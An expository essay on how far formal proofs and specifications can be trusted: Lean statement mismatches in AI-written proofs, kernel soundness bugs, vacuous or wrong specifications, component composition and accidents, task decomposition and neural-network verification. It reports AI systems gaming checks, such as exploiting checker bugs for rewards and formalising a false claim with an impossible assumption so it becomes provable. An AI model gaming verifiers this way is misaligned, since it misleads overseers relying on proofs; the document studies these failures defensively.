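Buzzard first considers whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He gives a two-line Lean version that is false, though it looks right. It covers all natural numbers a, b and c and every n of at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

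Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the author had excluded zero but typed n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, Lean would have accepted a proof of only that case, which mathematicians settled in the 18th century.

A similar problem arose on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and the code may be correct for what it does state, but a reader who saw only that it had passed would wrongly conclude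 that Lean had checked the main theorem. Buzzard has no reason to expect the other papers to fail his tests, but he says many of them have not been tested yet.

Reading the statement can also be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The file that contains the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines hold definitions that a reader needs to understand the theorem. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He writes that Axiom's proof of the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

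A successful proof is evidence against some errors in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list of finite simple groups. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and no proof of it could exist. But a successful proof doesn't rule out errors that make the claim too weak. If one definition admitted every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. A reader with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that are too broad.

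Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Anthropic asked him to examine Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran it in isolation from the rest of his computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. Checking a proof of this size is beyond an ordinary laptop, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

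Fermat's Last Theorem is otherwise a favourable case. Claude wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The proof is 13 million lines long. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq, another proof assistant, took about 60,000, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A program called comparator confirmed that the theorem it proves is stated the same way as in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check line by line, so a reader who trusts Mathlib's short statement doesn't need to read the rest of the proof.

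Authors can make this easier for new theorems too. Axiom's system AxiomProver puts the statement in one file and the proof in another, as Ono and Zhang explain in an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), so readers know where to find the statement.

### Errors in the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no "sorry" and that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. The disproof exploited a mistake in how Lean's kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan cut it down to a small proof of "False", a statement that can never hold. Anyone with such a proof can prove any theorem, because every statement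 follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after his report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Rechecking with a second program might not have helped. According to the release notes for Lean version 4.32.2 (2026), the error could get past comparator. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have the same error, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's error and a different one in nanoda.

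The developers found and fixed other errors that summer. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for Lean version 4.32.1 (2026), only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it, and comparator was unaffected. A later error let a false proof past both the kernel and nanoda, though Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying check marks beside a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in a function outside the kernel that cuts up text, according to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

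These cases matter for AI safety because developers reward AI systems for getting proofs accepted, and a system may find it easier to exploit an error in the checker than to prove the theorem. Formal checking still has a large advantage over human or AI judgement. If a checker accepts a proof of "False", it is certainly broken, and the proof can be short enough for anyone to test. People can repair a checker faster than a reviewer's judgement, and one repair fixes the error for every future proof and lets them recheck old ones. Anyone relying on an untrusted author's proof should still run several checkers, and run them again when new versions appear.

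### A true theorem with a doubtful explanation

Most readers of a mathematical paper read the argument in English, which may differ from the one that Lean checked. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a proof based on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked it to write this argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof, but that proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it did not confirm the original argument.

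They trace the problem to the usual test of success. The AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing checks whether the reasoning still matches the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it proves less than the paper states. In another step, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different methods.

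Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct. They say the written proof needs ordinary review, but they don't claim that it is wrong. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it could matter to a mathematician who uses the bound with m + 4 derivatives in other work, because Lean never checked that version.

They also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because resolving its ambiguities can require answers to unsolvable problems. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about all possible texts, and little follows from it about any particular one. A mathematician comparing one theorem with two lines of Lean has a far easier task and can ask the author to reword an ambiguous sentence.

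A translation that stays close to the original can reveal mistakes that a looser one would silently repair. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system designed to preserve a paper's assumptions, results and proof methods when translating it. The system produced checked proofs of two results from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and exposed a gap in another published proof.

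### Proving that programs do not crash

The best-known success in software verification before AI could write proofs was seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its makers proved that the code meets its specification for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. Few companies could afford this much work, and most software changes too often for such a slow method.

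In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a much larger project, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash.

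Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has small test programs that feed it inputs. The researchers automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input would cause a failure. The proofs cover 239 test programs and show that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

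The proofs fill 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overwrite memory. These figures come from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

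Christiano's method could confirm security holes but could not show that code had none. Claude's proofs certify that one class of faults is absent, in programs that were not designed for proof. They also support part of what Wentworth said, because finding a certificate took far more text than the program contains, and only the final check takes little work.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer project look stronger than it is in one respect. The newer project's specification is almost the same for every program, so nobody had to work out what each library is for. A library for reading XML could meet it and still return the wrong text. The seL4 proof is a much stronger result because it covers what the kernel is supposed to do. Claude came closer to this when it proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows the published standard for the format.

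The guarantees also apply only to the 239 test programs, and another application might call the same library differently. They cover code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers, and they assume that a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. In the same month, the security company Zellic published a proof about a complete x86 program. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that proving facts about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A single model of the processor can also be used for programs written in many languages.

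Anything outside the proof can still fail. *Who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been verified in Lean. The fuzzing found two problems, both outside the proved code, which contained no errors. One input could make the program stop working, because nobody had written a specification for that part. The other problem was a memory error in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that runs alongside every Lean program.

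Correct code can also be very hard to prove correct. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of a function that works through a list. Proving it correct in a proof assistant may be easy if the function starts from one end of the list but hard if it starts from the other. Asking an AI system for a program and its proof together can therefore take less work than asking for the proof later.

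### Wrong and empty specifications

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what was meant, because the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. If the specification adds that every item in the input must appear in the output, a program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The full requirement is that the output is in order and contains each item exactly as many times as the input does.

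Experts make such mistakes too. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming tasks that tests whether AI systems can turn an English description into a formal specification, write the program and prove that it is correct. In the original 2025 tests, no system completed more than one task. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer AI agents on CLEVER and found that 80 of its 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

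The best agent completed up to 96.2 percent of the tasks that had sound specifications, from start to finish. Under CLEVER's own scoring, the agents succeeded on at most 59 of the 161 tasks, mainly because an agent had to prove that its specification was equivalent to the official one, which is impossible when the agent's specification is correct and the official one is wrong. The rule also accepted some useless matches, because any two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent.

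English descriptions can also be ambiguous. For 105 tasks that Claude had failed under this rule, the researchers asked it for every reasonable reading of the description. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced matched the official version. Many of the others failed because the official version was wrong, but the researchers also found 13 tasks in the full set where the agents and the human authors had chosen different, equally defensible readings.

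*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that benchmarks for AI programming should require proofs. This would make them more demanding, but the CLEVER results suggest that someone would first have to check the specifications as carefully as the agents' work.

When an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it may choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, in which an AI system had to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's Lean version required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. A statement with an impossible assumption is true whatever its conclusion, so the wrong answer became provable.

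Another study they cite tested an agent on graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In a third study, on program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. So a second AI system helps with checking, but it can't yet replace a careful reader.

Tolmach and Klaus also warn about proofs that concern a model of a program rather than the program itself. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Descriptions by leading AI models scored near 100 percent for correct syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

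Mechanical translation reduces this risk. If a program translates the code by fixed rules, engineers can prove the rules correct once and reuse them. When both sides of a translation are formal, AI can supply a proof that they agree. Theorem did this for all 1,276 statements in a textbook, translating them from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. But every specification starts as an English sentence or an idea in someone's head, and it is impossible to prove that a formal statement agrees with either.

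### Reading the specification instead of the program

Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the human work will consist of writing and reading specifications, though he thinks writing a specification is still far easier than writing a proof. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the blockchain company Succinct, already describes this change. Claude produced the company's proofs with little human involvement, so the definitions and statements that people had to trust took more effort than the proofs. Succinct's engineers found these much easier to review when they placed each English theorem beside its Lean version.

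This change helps only if a specification is easier to understand than the program it describes. That is clearly true of sorting, where two short requirements cover every sorting program, including fast ones with hundreds of lines. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the blockchain developer Category, gives a more practical example. Category's system has complicated rules about when an account may spend its reserve balance, but the main property Category proved fits in one sentence: any transaction the network accepts must be able to pay its fees. Specifications also take less work to read if many programs share them. Someone who understands what "does not crash" means for one of Claude's 239 test programs understands it for nearly all of them.

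The full specification of a payroll program has to include every tax band, allowance and exception, so it may be about as long as the program and just as hard to read. Writing the rules twice can expose differences between the two versions, but someone still has to read the rules to check that they say what was meant. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that correctness becomes harder to define the closer software is to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a precise job, and a user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists.

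Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust. The Ethereum Foundation did this for a system that Succinct had partly verified, going through the code and listing what the proofs assume and establish. One assumption was that the links between separately proved parts work correctly.

Wentworth's doubt, that people often don't know which flaws to look for, applies even to a short, readable specification. The two sorting requirements are easy to read, but someone who had thought only of the first might reread it many times without noticing that an empty list would pass. No short certificate can show that a specification omits nothing important. This problem is worst for the broad specifications in the framework for guaranteed safe AI, such as one that forbids harm to people.

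The best reply extends Christiano's answer about security holes. An overseer can give the specification to several AI systems and reward them for writing the worst program that satisfies it. Finding a damaging program may take great skill, but the proof assistant can confirm that it meets the specification, and a person can run it and see that it returns an empty list. The overseer then adds the missing requirement and repeats the search. People only have to recognise an omission when they see its result, rather than think of every omission in advance. This will often work for a sorting program or a bank's payment system, where bad results are obvious. It will work less well for a research plan or a medical policy, because a harmful result may take years to appear or may look like a success to the person judging it.

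## Whether sound parts make a sound whole, and what dividing the work costs

A large system usually has a specification for each part. Even if every part meets its own specification, someone still has to show that the parts together do what the whole system is supposed to do. Engineers have a well-developed method for this, and several expensive accidents show where it can go wrong. Researchers experimenting with AI systems have also begun to measure how much results improve or worsen when several models share a task.

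### Proving the parts and checking the joins

In *assume–guarantee reasoning*, each part's specification states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees while those assumptions hold. Few parts can guarantee anything without assumptions. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a circuit whose input wires should each carry a 0 or a 1. If the voltage on one wire is halfway between the two, the circuit won't produce a proper output.

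Suppose a self-driving car has an obstacle detector and a brake controller. The detector assumes clear weather and a speed of at most 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It guarantees that it will report any stationary obstacle while the car is still at least 60 metres away. The controller guarantees that the car never exceeds 20 metres per second. It also guarantees that the car will stop in time, assuming that the road is dry and that a report arrives at least 50 metres before the obstacle. To prove this, engineers note that the controller takes half a second to react and then slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so the car needs

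20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

They then check that each part meets the other's requirements. The controller needs 50 metres of warning, and the detector gives 60. The detector needs the car to travel at no more than 20 metres per second, which the controller guarantees. No part guarantees clear weather or a dry road, so these remain assumptions of the whole system. If they hold, the car never hits a stationary obstacle.

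The proof about the brakes doesn't depend on how the detector processes images, only on the number 60, so the company can install any detector that meets the same guarantee. Abadi and Lamport point out that the assumptions needed about a part are often far simpler than its full specification. This saves a great deal of work in large systems. If ten parts can each be in 1,000 states, the whole system may have 10^30 combinations of states, while separate checks have to cover only 10,000 states and the joins between parts.

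*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for "part M guarantees P in any system that satisfies A". In the simplest rule, if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ holds and M₂ guarantees A without assumptions, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli and describes it as a central tool of model checking, in which a program examines the states a system can reach.

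### When each part relies on the other

The simple rule doesn't cover parts that rely on each other. Suppose the controller has no speedometer and relies on the detector to measure speed from its images. The detector measures speed correctly only up to 20 metres per second, and the controller stays within that limit only if the measurements are correct.

This arrangement is still safe if each part keeps its promise until some time after the other has broken its own. Both promises hold when the car is standing still. For anything to go wrong later, one part would have to break its promise first, or both would have to break theirs at once, and the condition rules out both.

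Abadi and Lamport show that the same reasoning fails for other promises. In their example, two programs each store a number that starts at 0, and each repeatedly copies the other's number. One promise is that a program's number will always be 0 if the other's always is. This holds for both programs, and both numbers do stay at 0. Another promise is that a program's number will *eventually* be 1 if the other's eventually is. This also holds for both programs, but neither number ever becomes 1.

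"Always 0" can be broken only at a particular moment, so one program would have to break it first, but "eventually 1" has no such moment because there is always more time to wait. Circular reasoning is therefore easier to justify for promises that something bad will never happen, which computer scientists call *safety properties*, than for promises that something good will eventually happen. For example, two reviewers who each promise to read a report's sources if the other does can both keep their promises without either of them reading the sources.

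### Ariane 5 and the Mars Climate Orbiter

The proof about the car applies only up to 20 metres per second. A car with the same parts travelling at 25 metres per second would need 75 metres to stop. Even if the detector still gave 60 metres of warning, the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

A mistake of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after ignition, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to navigation unit software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One module, which aligned the unit before launch, served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight because Ariane 4 had once needed it to.

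The module converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit, and the navigation unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

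The developers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables that might become too large, protected four and left three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, say the analysis behind this choice was right for Ariane 4. They call the accident a "reuse specification error", because an obscure document mentioned the limit on the number but the code did not. They argue that if the module had stated the limit as a condition on its input, a competent team would probably have found the conflict. (Meyer created a programming language, Eiffel, in which programmers write such conditions into the code.)

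A written condition helps only if someone compares it with the new circumstances. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. When engineers simulated complete flights, they replaced the navigation units with other software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for the replacement but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit.

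NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 through a different kind of mistake. According to the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999), one ground program gave the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the program that calculated the trajectory treated the figures as newton-seconds. Every effect was therefore understated by a factor of 4.45. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated over nine months. The planned closest approach to Mars was 226 kilometres. Later calculations put the actual distance at 57 kilometres, and the spacecraft could not have survived below about 80 kilometres.

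In the orbiter's case, the interface document already required metric units, and the program that supplied the data violated that requirement. Checking the program against it would have found the error. Checking the navigation unit against its written requirements would not have prevented the loss of Ariane 5, because those requirements left out the new trajectory. The orbiter's navigators also had a warning, since calculations that used only one type of tracking data consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the others did, but nobody resolved the difference.

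### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks such cases show a basic fault in how engineers approach safety. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that accidents often happen even when every component meets its requirements. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in December 1999 although its landing legs and software both met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so their program switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

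More reliable parts would not have prevented this. Leveson adds that reliability can conflict with safety, because a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does. Requirements can also conflict with each other. A train's doors must stay shut unless the train is at a platform, but they must also open anywhere in an emergency.

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most losses involving software now come from errors in requirements, where the developers made a wrong assumption about the equipment the software controls or overlooked a state that equipment could be in. She would therefore begin with constraints on the whole system, including its operators and managers, and work out what each part must do to maintain them.

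A defender of assume–guarantee reasoning can reply that the lander lacked an interface requirement. The software assumed that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, but nothing in the legs' design guaranteed this. Writing down the assumption and comparing it with the legs' behaviour would have revealed the mismatch. On this view, the accident shows only that one interface was unsound.

Ladkin (2018), in *Component Reliability and System Safety*, describes a similar failure from his own work. His group's security policy at Bielefeld University depended on the university's network administrators keeping intruders out. After a break-in, an administrator told him that the administrators couldn't do everything and that he should take better precautions. In Ladkin's view, the two sides had an agreement that the administrator had conveniently forgotten. Ladkin also objects that civil aviation became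 one of the safest complex technologies by rigorously pursuing reliable components. That is true, but aviation doesn't rely on reliable components alone. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, notes that the American regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because it has to consider how their components interact.

The reply about interface requirements is logically correct, but much easier to make after the accident. Before the flight, someone would have had to realise that unfolding legs might produce a signal. Leveson's argument shows that assume–guarantee reasoning can check only the assumptions people have thought to write down, though it doesn't refute the method.

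Rushby suggests using a computer to look for the missing assumptions. His example is a pair of identical processors that do the same calculation. A checker passes on the result if the two agree and raises an alarm if they differ. The design obviously assumes that two faulty processors will not give the same wrong answer. A program that searched an abstract model of the design for counterexamples found further assumptions. For instance, the part that distributes the input might send a different wrong number to each processor, and both numbers might produce the same result. If each processor also passes its input to the checker, the checker will detect the difference, but it can't detect an error if both processors receive the same wrong number. The search is also limited by the model, in which the checker never fails.

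### One hundred workers

When a system with many parts fails, it can be very hard to tell which part was at fault. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers build an expensive product that they can't test repeatedly. It works only if all 100 do their jobs correctly. Even after the product fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector can't tell whether he did his job correctly. Finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project.

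Suppose each worker is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 are right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so the product fails 63 percent of the time. When it does, the probability that this particular worker made a mistake is 0.01 / 0.63, or about 1.6 percent, compared with 1 percent before anyone knew the result. The failure tells him almost nothing about his own work. Developers who trained a team of 100 AI agents only on whether the final product worked would have the same problem, which is a practical reason to supervise individual steps, as Ought proposed.

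Now suppose someone checks each part before assembly, and the check catches and repairs 95 percent of errors. Each part is then wrong only 0.05 percent of the time, and the probability that all 100 are right rises to

0.9995^100 ≈ 0.95

The check also tells the worker whether his connector meets its requirement, though Leveson would still ask whether the requirement is right.

This calculation assumes that the check misses errors independently across parts. If the misses tended to occur together, they would fall in fewer products, leaving more products free of errors. A greater danger is that the checker shares the producer's blind spots, as AI checkers often do, and catches fewer errors than its test results suggest. If it catches only half, the probability of a sound product falls to 61 percent. Backups also fail when they share the blind spots of the system they back up, as happened on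 Ariane 5.

The 95 percent figure also leaves out interactions between parts. One hundred parts form 4,950 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-10,000 chance of interfering in a way nobody foresaw, the chance that none did would be only 61 percent. If the parts formed a chain and each could affect only the next one, there would be 99 pairs to consider and the chance would be 99 percent.

Aircraft designers limit interference through *partitioning*, which prevents programs on a shared computer from affecting one another except through permitted channels. Drexler's open agency model similarly restricts what passes between AI systems. According to Rushby, partitioning alone can guarantee that secret information never reaches a program that should not have it. But partitioning doesn't guarantee that the permitted messages are correct, so engineers still have to verify those interactions.

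### A million moves without an error

Ought studied the division of intellectual work with human participants before AI models were good enough to take their place. It called the idea *factored cognition*. In one type of experiment, each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and could pass only code and written notes to the next. These experiments were small and did not settle which hard problems people can solve this way.

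Wentworth is pessimistic about dividing questions repeatedly, as Christiano's HCH does. He thinks that delegation usually goes badly because the person delegating doesn't know what to look for, and that HCH would repeat this problem at every level. He compares HCH to a large bureaucracy and guesses that Christiano has a much higher opinion of large organisations than he does.

AI models later made it possible to try dividing work into very small parts on a huge scale. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution themselves had mostly succeeded with up to five or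 six disks and failed completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues handled each move separately, using calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. They repeated the call for each move until one answer had three more votes than any other. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

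Their formula shows why voting helps so much. If a single answer is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the probability of completing s moves without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the measured rate, it has practically no chance of completing the puzzle with a single answer per move. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent.

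Voting works only when the parts are small. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong will write out 10,000 moves correctly less than once in 20,000 attempts, so two correct answers would almost never appear to outvote the wrong ones. Small parts also keep the model from being distracted by its own earlier work. *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same single-move method on this puzzle and another, explains that discarding the history stops errors from building up in the model's context.

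The formula assumes that repeated answers fail independently. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full experiment, though, some moves were much harder than average, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often and tended to fail on the same moves. If a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one on any single move, extra votes would have made failure more likely.

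The researchers supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, not whether they can work out what to do. The result is strong evidence that dividing the work and voting can remove execution errors, but it doesn't show that a model can find a good way to divide a problem nobody has solved.

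### Teams compared with single agents

Most real tasks have no known strategy and no obvious list of steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams on six sets of more realistic tasks. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agents. Some teams had a coordinator, in some the agents exchanged messages as equals, some combined the two, and in others the agents worked separately and their results were pooled at the end.

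| Task | Type of team | Change in performance compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | With a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Equals exchanging messages | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All types | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent completed 30 percent of the tasks, a gain of 80.8 percent would raise this to 54 percent, and a loss of 70 percent would reduce it to 9 percent.

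Teams also did worse on tasks that required many tools. The agents split a fixed total budget, so each might not have enough left to use the tools well. Extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so if that threshold still holds, teams will now help with fewer of the same tasks. A developer who gives a team a larger budget may see better results than Kim and colleagues did.

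The study also found that teams whose agents worked alone amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4, because the coordinator could catch some mistakes before combining the results. This supports checking the parts before joining them, although even the checked teams amplified errors. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, but it picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of the task configurations held back for testing.

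The losses on game planning seem to conflict with the Hanoi result, since both tasks consist of steps that depend on earlier ones. The tasks probably differ in how much information each step requires. In the Towers of Hanoi, the position of the disks and the fixed strategy are enough to determine the next move. A plan for a game depends on many earlier choices and on what the player will need later. A single agent has all this in its context, while a team has to compress it into messages and may leave out something important.

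Tasks therefore divide well if each part can get everything it needs from a short message. In financial analysis, one agent can examine a company's revenue while another examines its debts, and both report a few figures. Searching many documents and testing separate functions of a program divide well too. Such tasks also suit assume–guarantee reasoning, because short messages are easier to specify.

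When agents divide a task with a shared constraint, they can break the constraint or miss the best solution even if each does its own part perfectly. Suppose two agents plan a trip with a budget of £1,000, one booking the flight and the other the hotel. If each knows only the total, they may spend £600 each. The customer can prevent this by giving each agent a limit of £500. This keeps the total within the budget, but the agents can no longer choose a £600 flight with a £300 hotel, even if that is the best trip. A single agent could consider every combination, but the customer would have to check its whole plan.

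Some requirements are harder to divide into limits on the parts. Outputs that are harmless on their own can combine into something harmful, and a checker who sees them one at a time may approve them all. Preventing this requires a check of the combination by someone who knows what the outputs are for or can see enough of them together to work it out.

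## What can be established about a single undivided model

Dividing a system into parts has drawbacks, so the case for doing it depends on how much people can learn about an undivided model. They can try to prove properties of the whole network, study what happens inside it, or read the reasoning it writes before answering.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can in principle prove facts about it, as they do about programs. The property they study most is *local robustness*, meaning that no small change to a particular input changes the network's answer. Suppose an image classifier correctly assigns image x₀ to class c, and let f_j(x) be the score it gives class j for image x. The classifier is robust at x₀ within a distance ε if

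f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The last condition means that no colour value in x differs from the one in x₀ by more than ε.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test set of images with 3,072 colour values, each of which may rise or fall by one step out of 255. A single proof therefore covers up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1466, far more than anyone could test, but they are all near-copies of one picture. If that picture shows a dog, the proof does not cover a photograph of the same dog from another angle. A proof covering all photographs of dogs would need a formula for "contains a dog", which nobody has.

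Most verifiers calculate a range for the values that each neuron can take. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If a third neuron adds these results, the simplest method gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. But the sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. The simplest method is sound, but it can't prove that the sum never exceeds 3. Better methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs, and they calculate the exact range in this example.

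Many networks also apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, a verifier can consider negative and nonnegative inputs to one neuron separately, then do the same for other neurons until every case has an answer. With k neurons whose inputs could be either, this may require checking 2^k cases.

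### Why exact checking is hard

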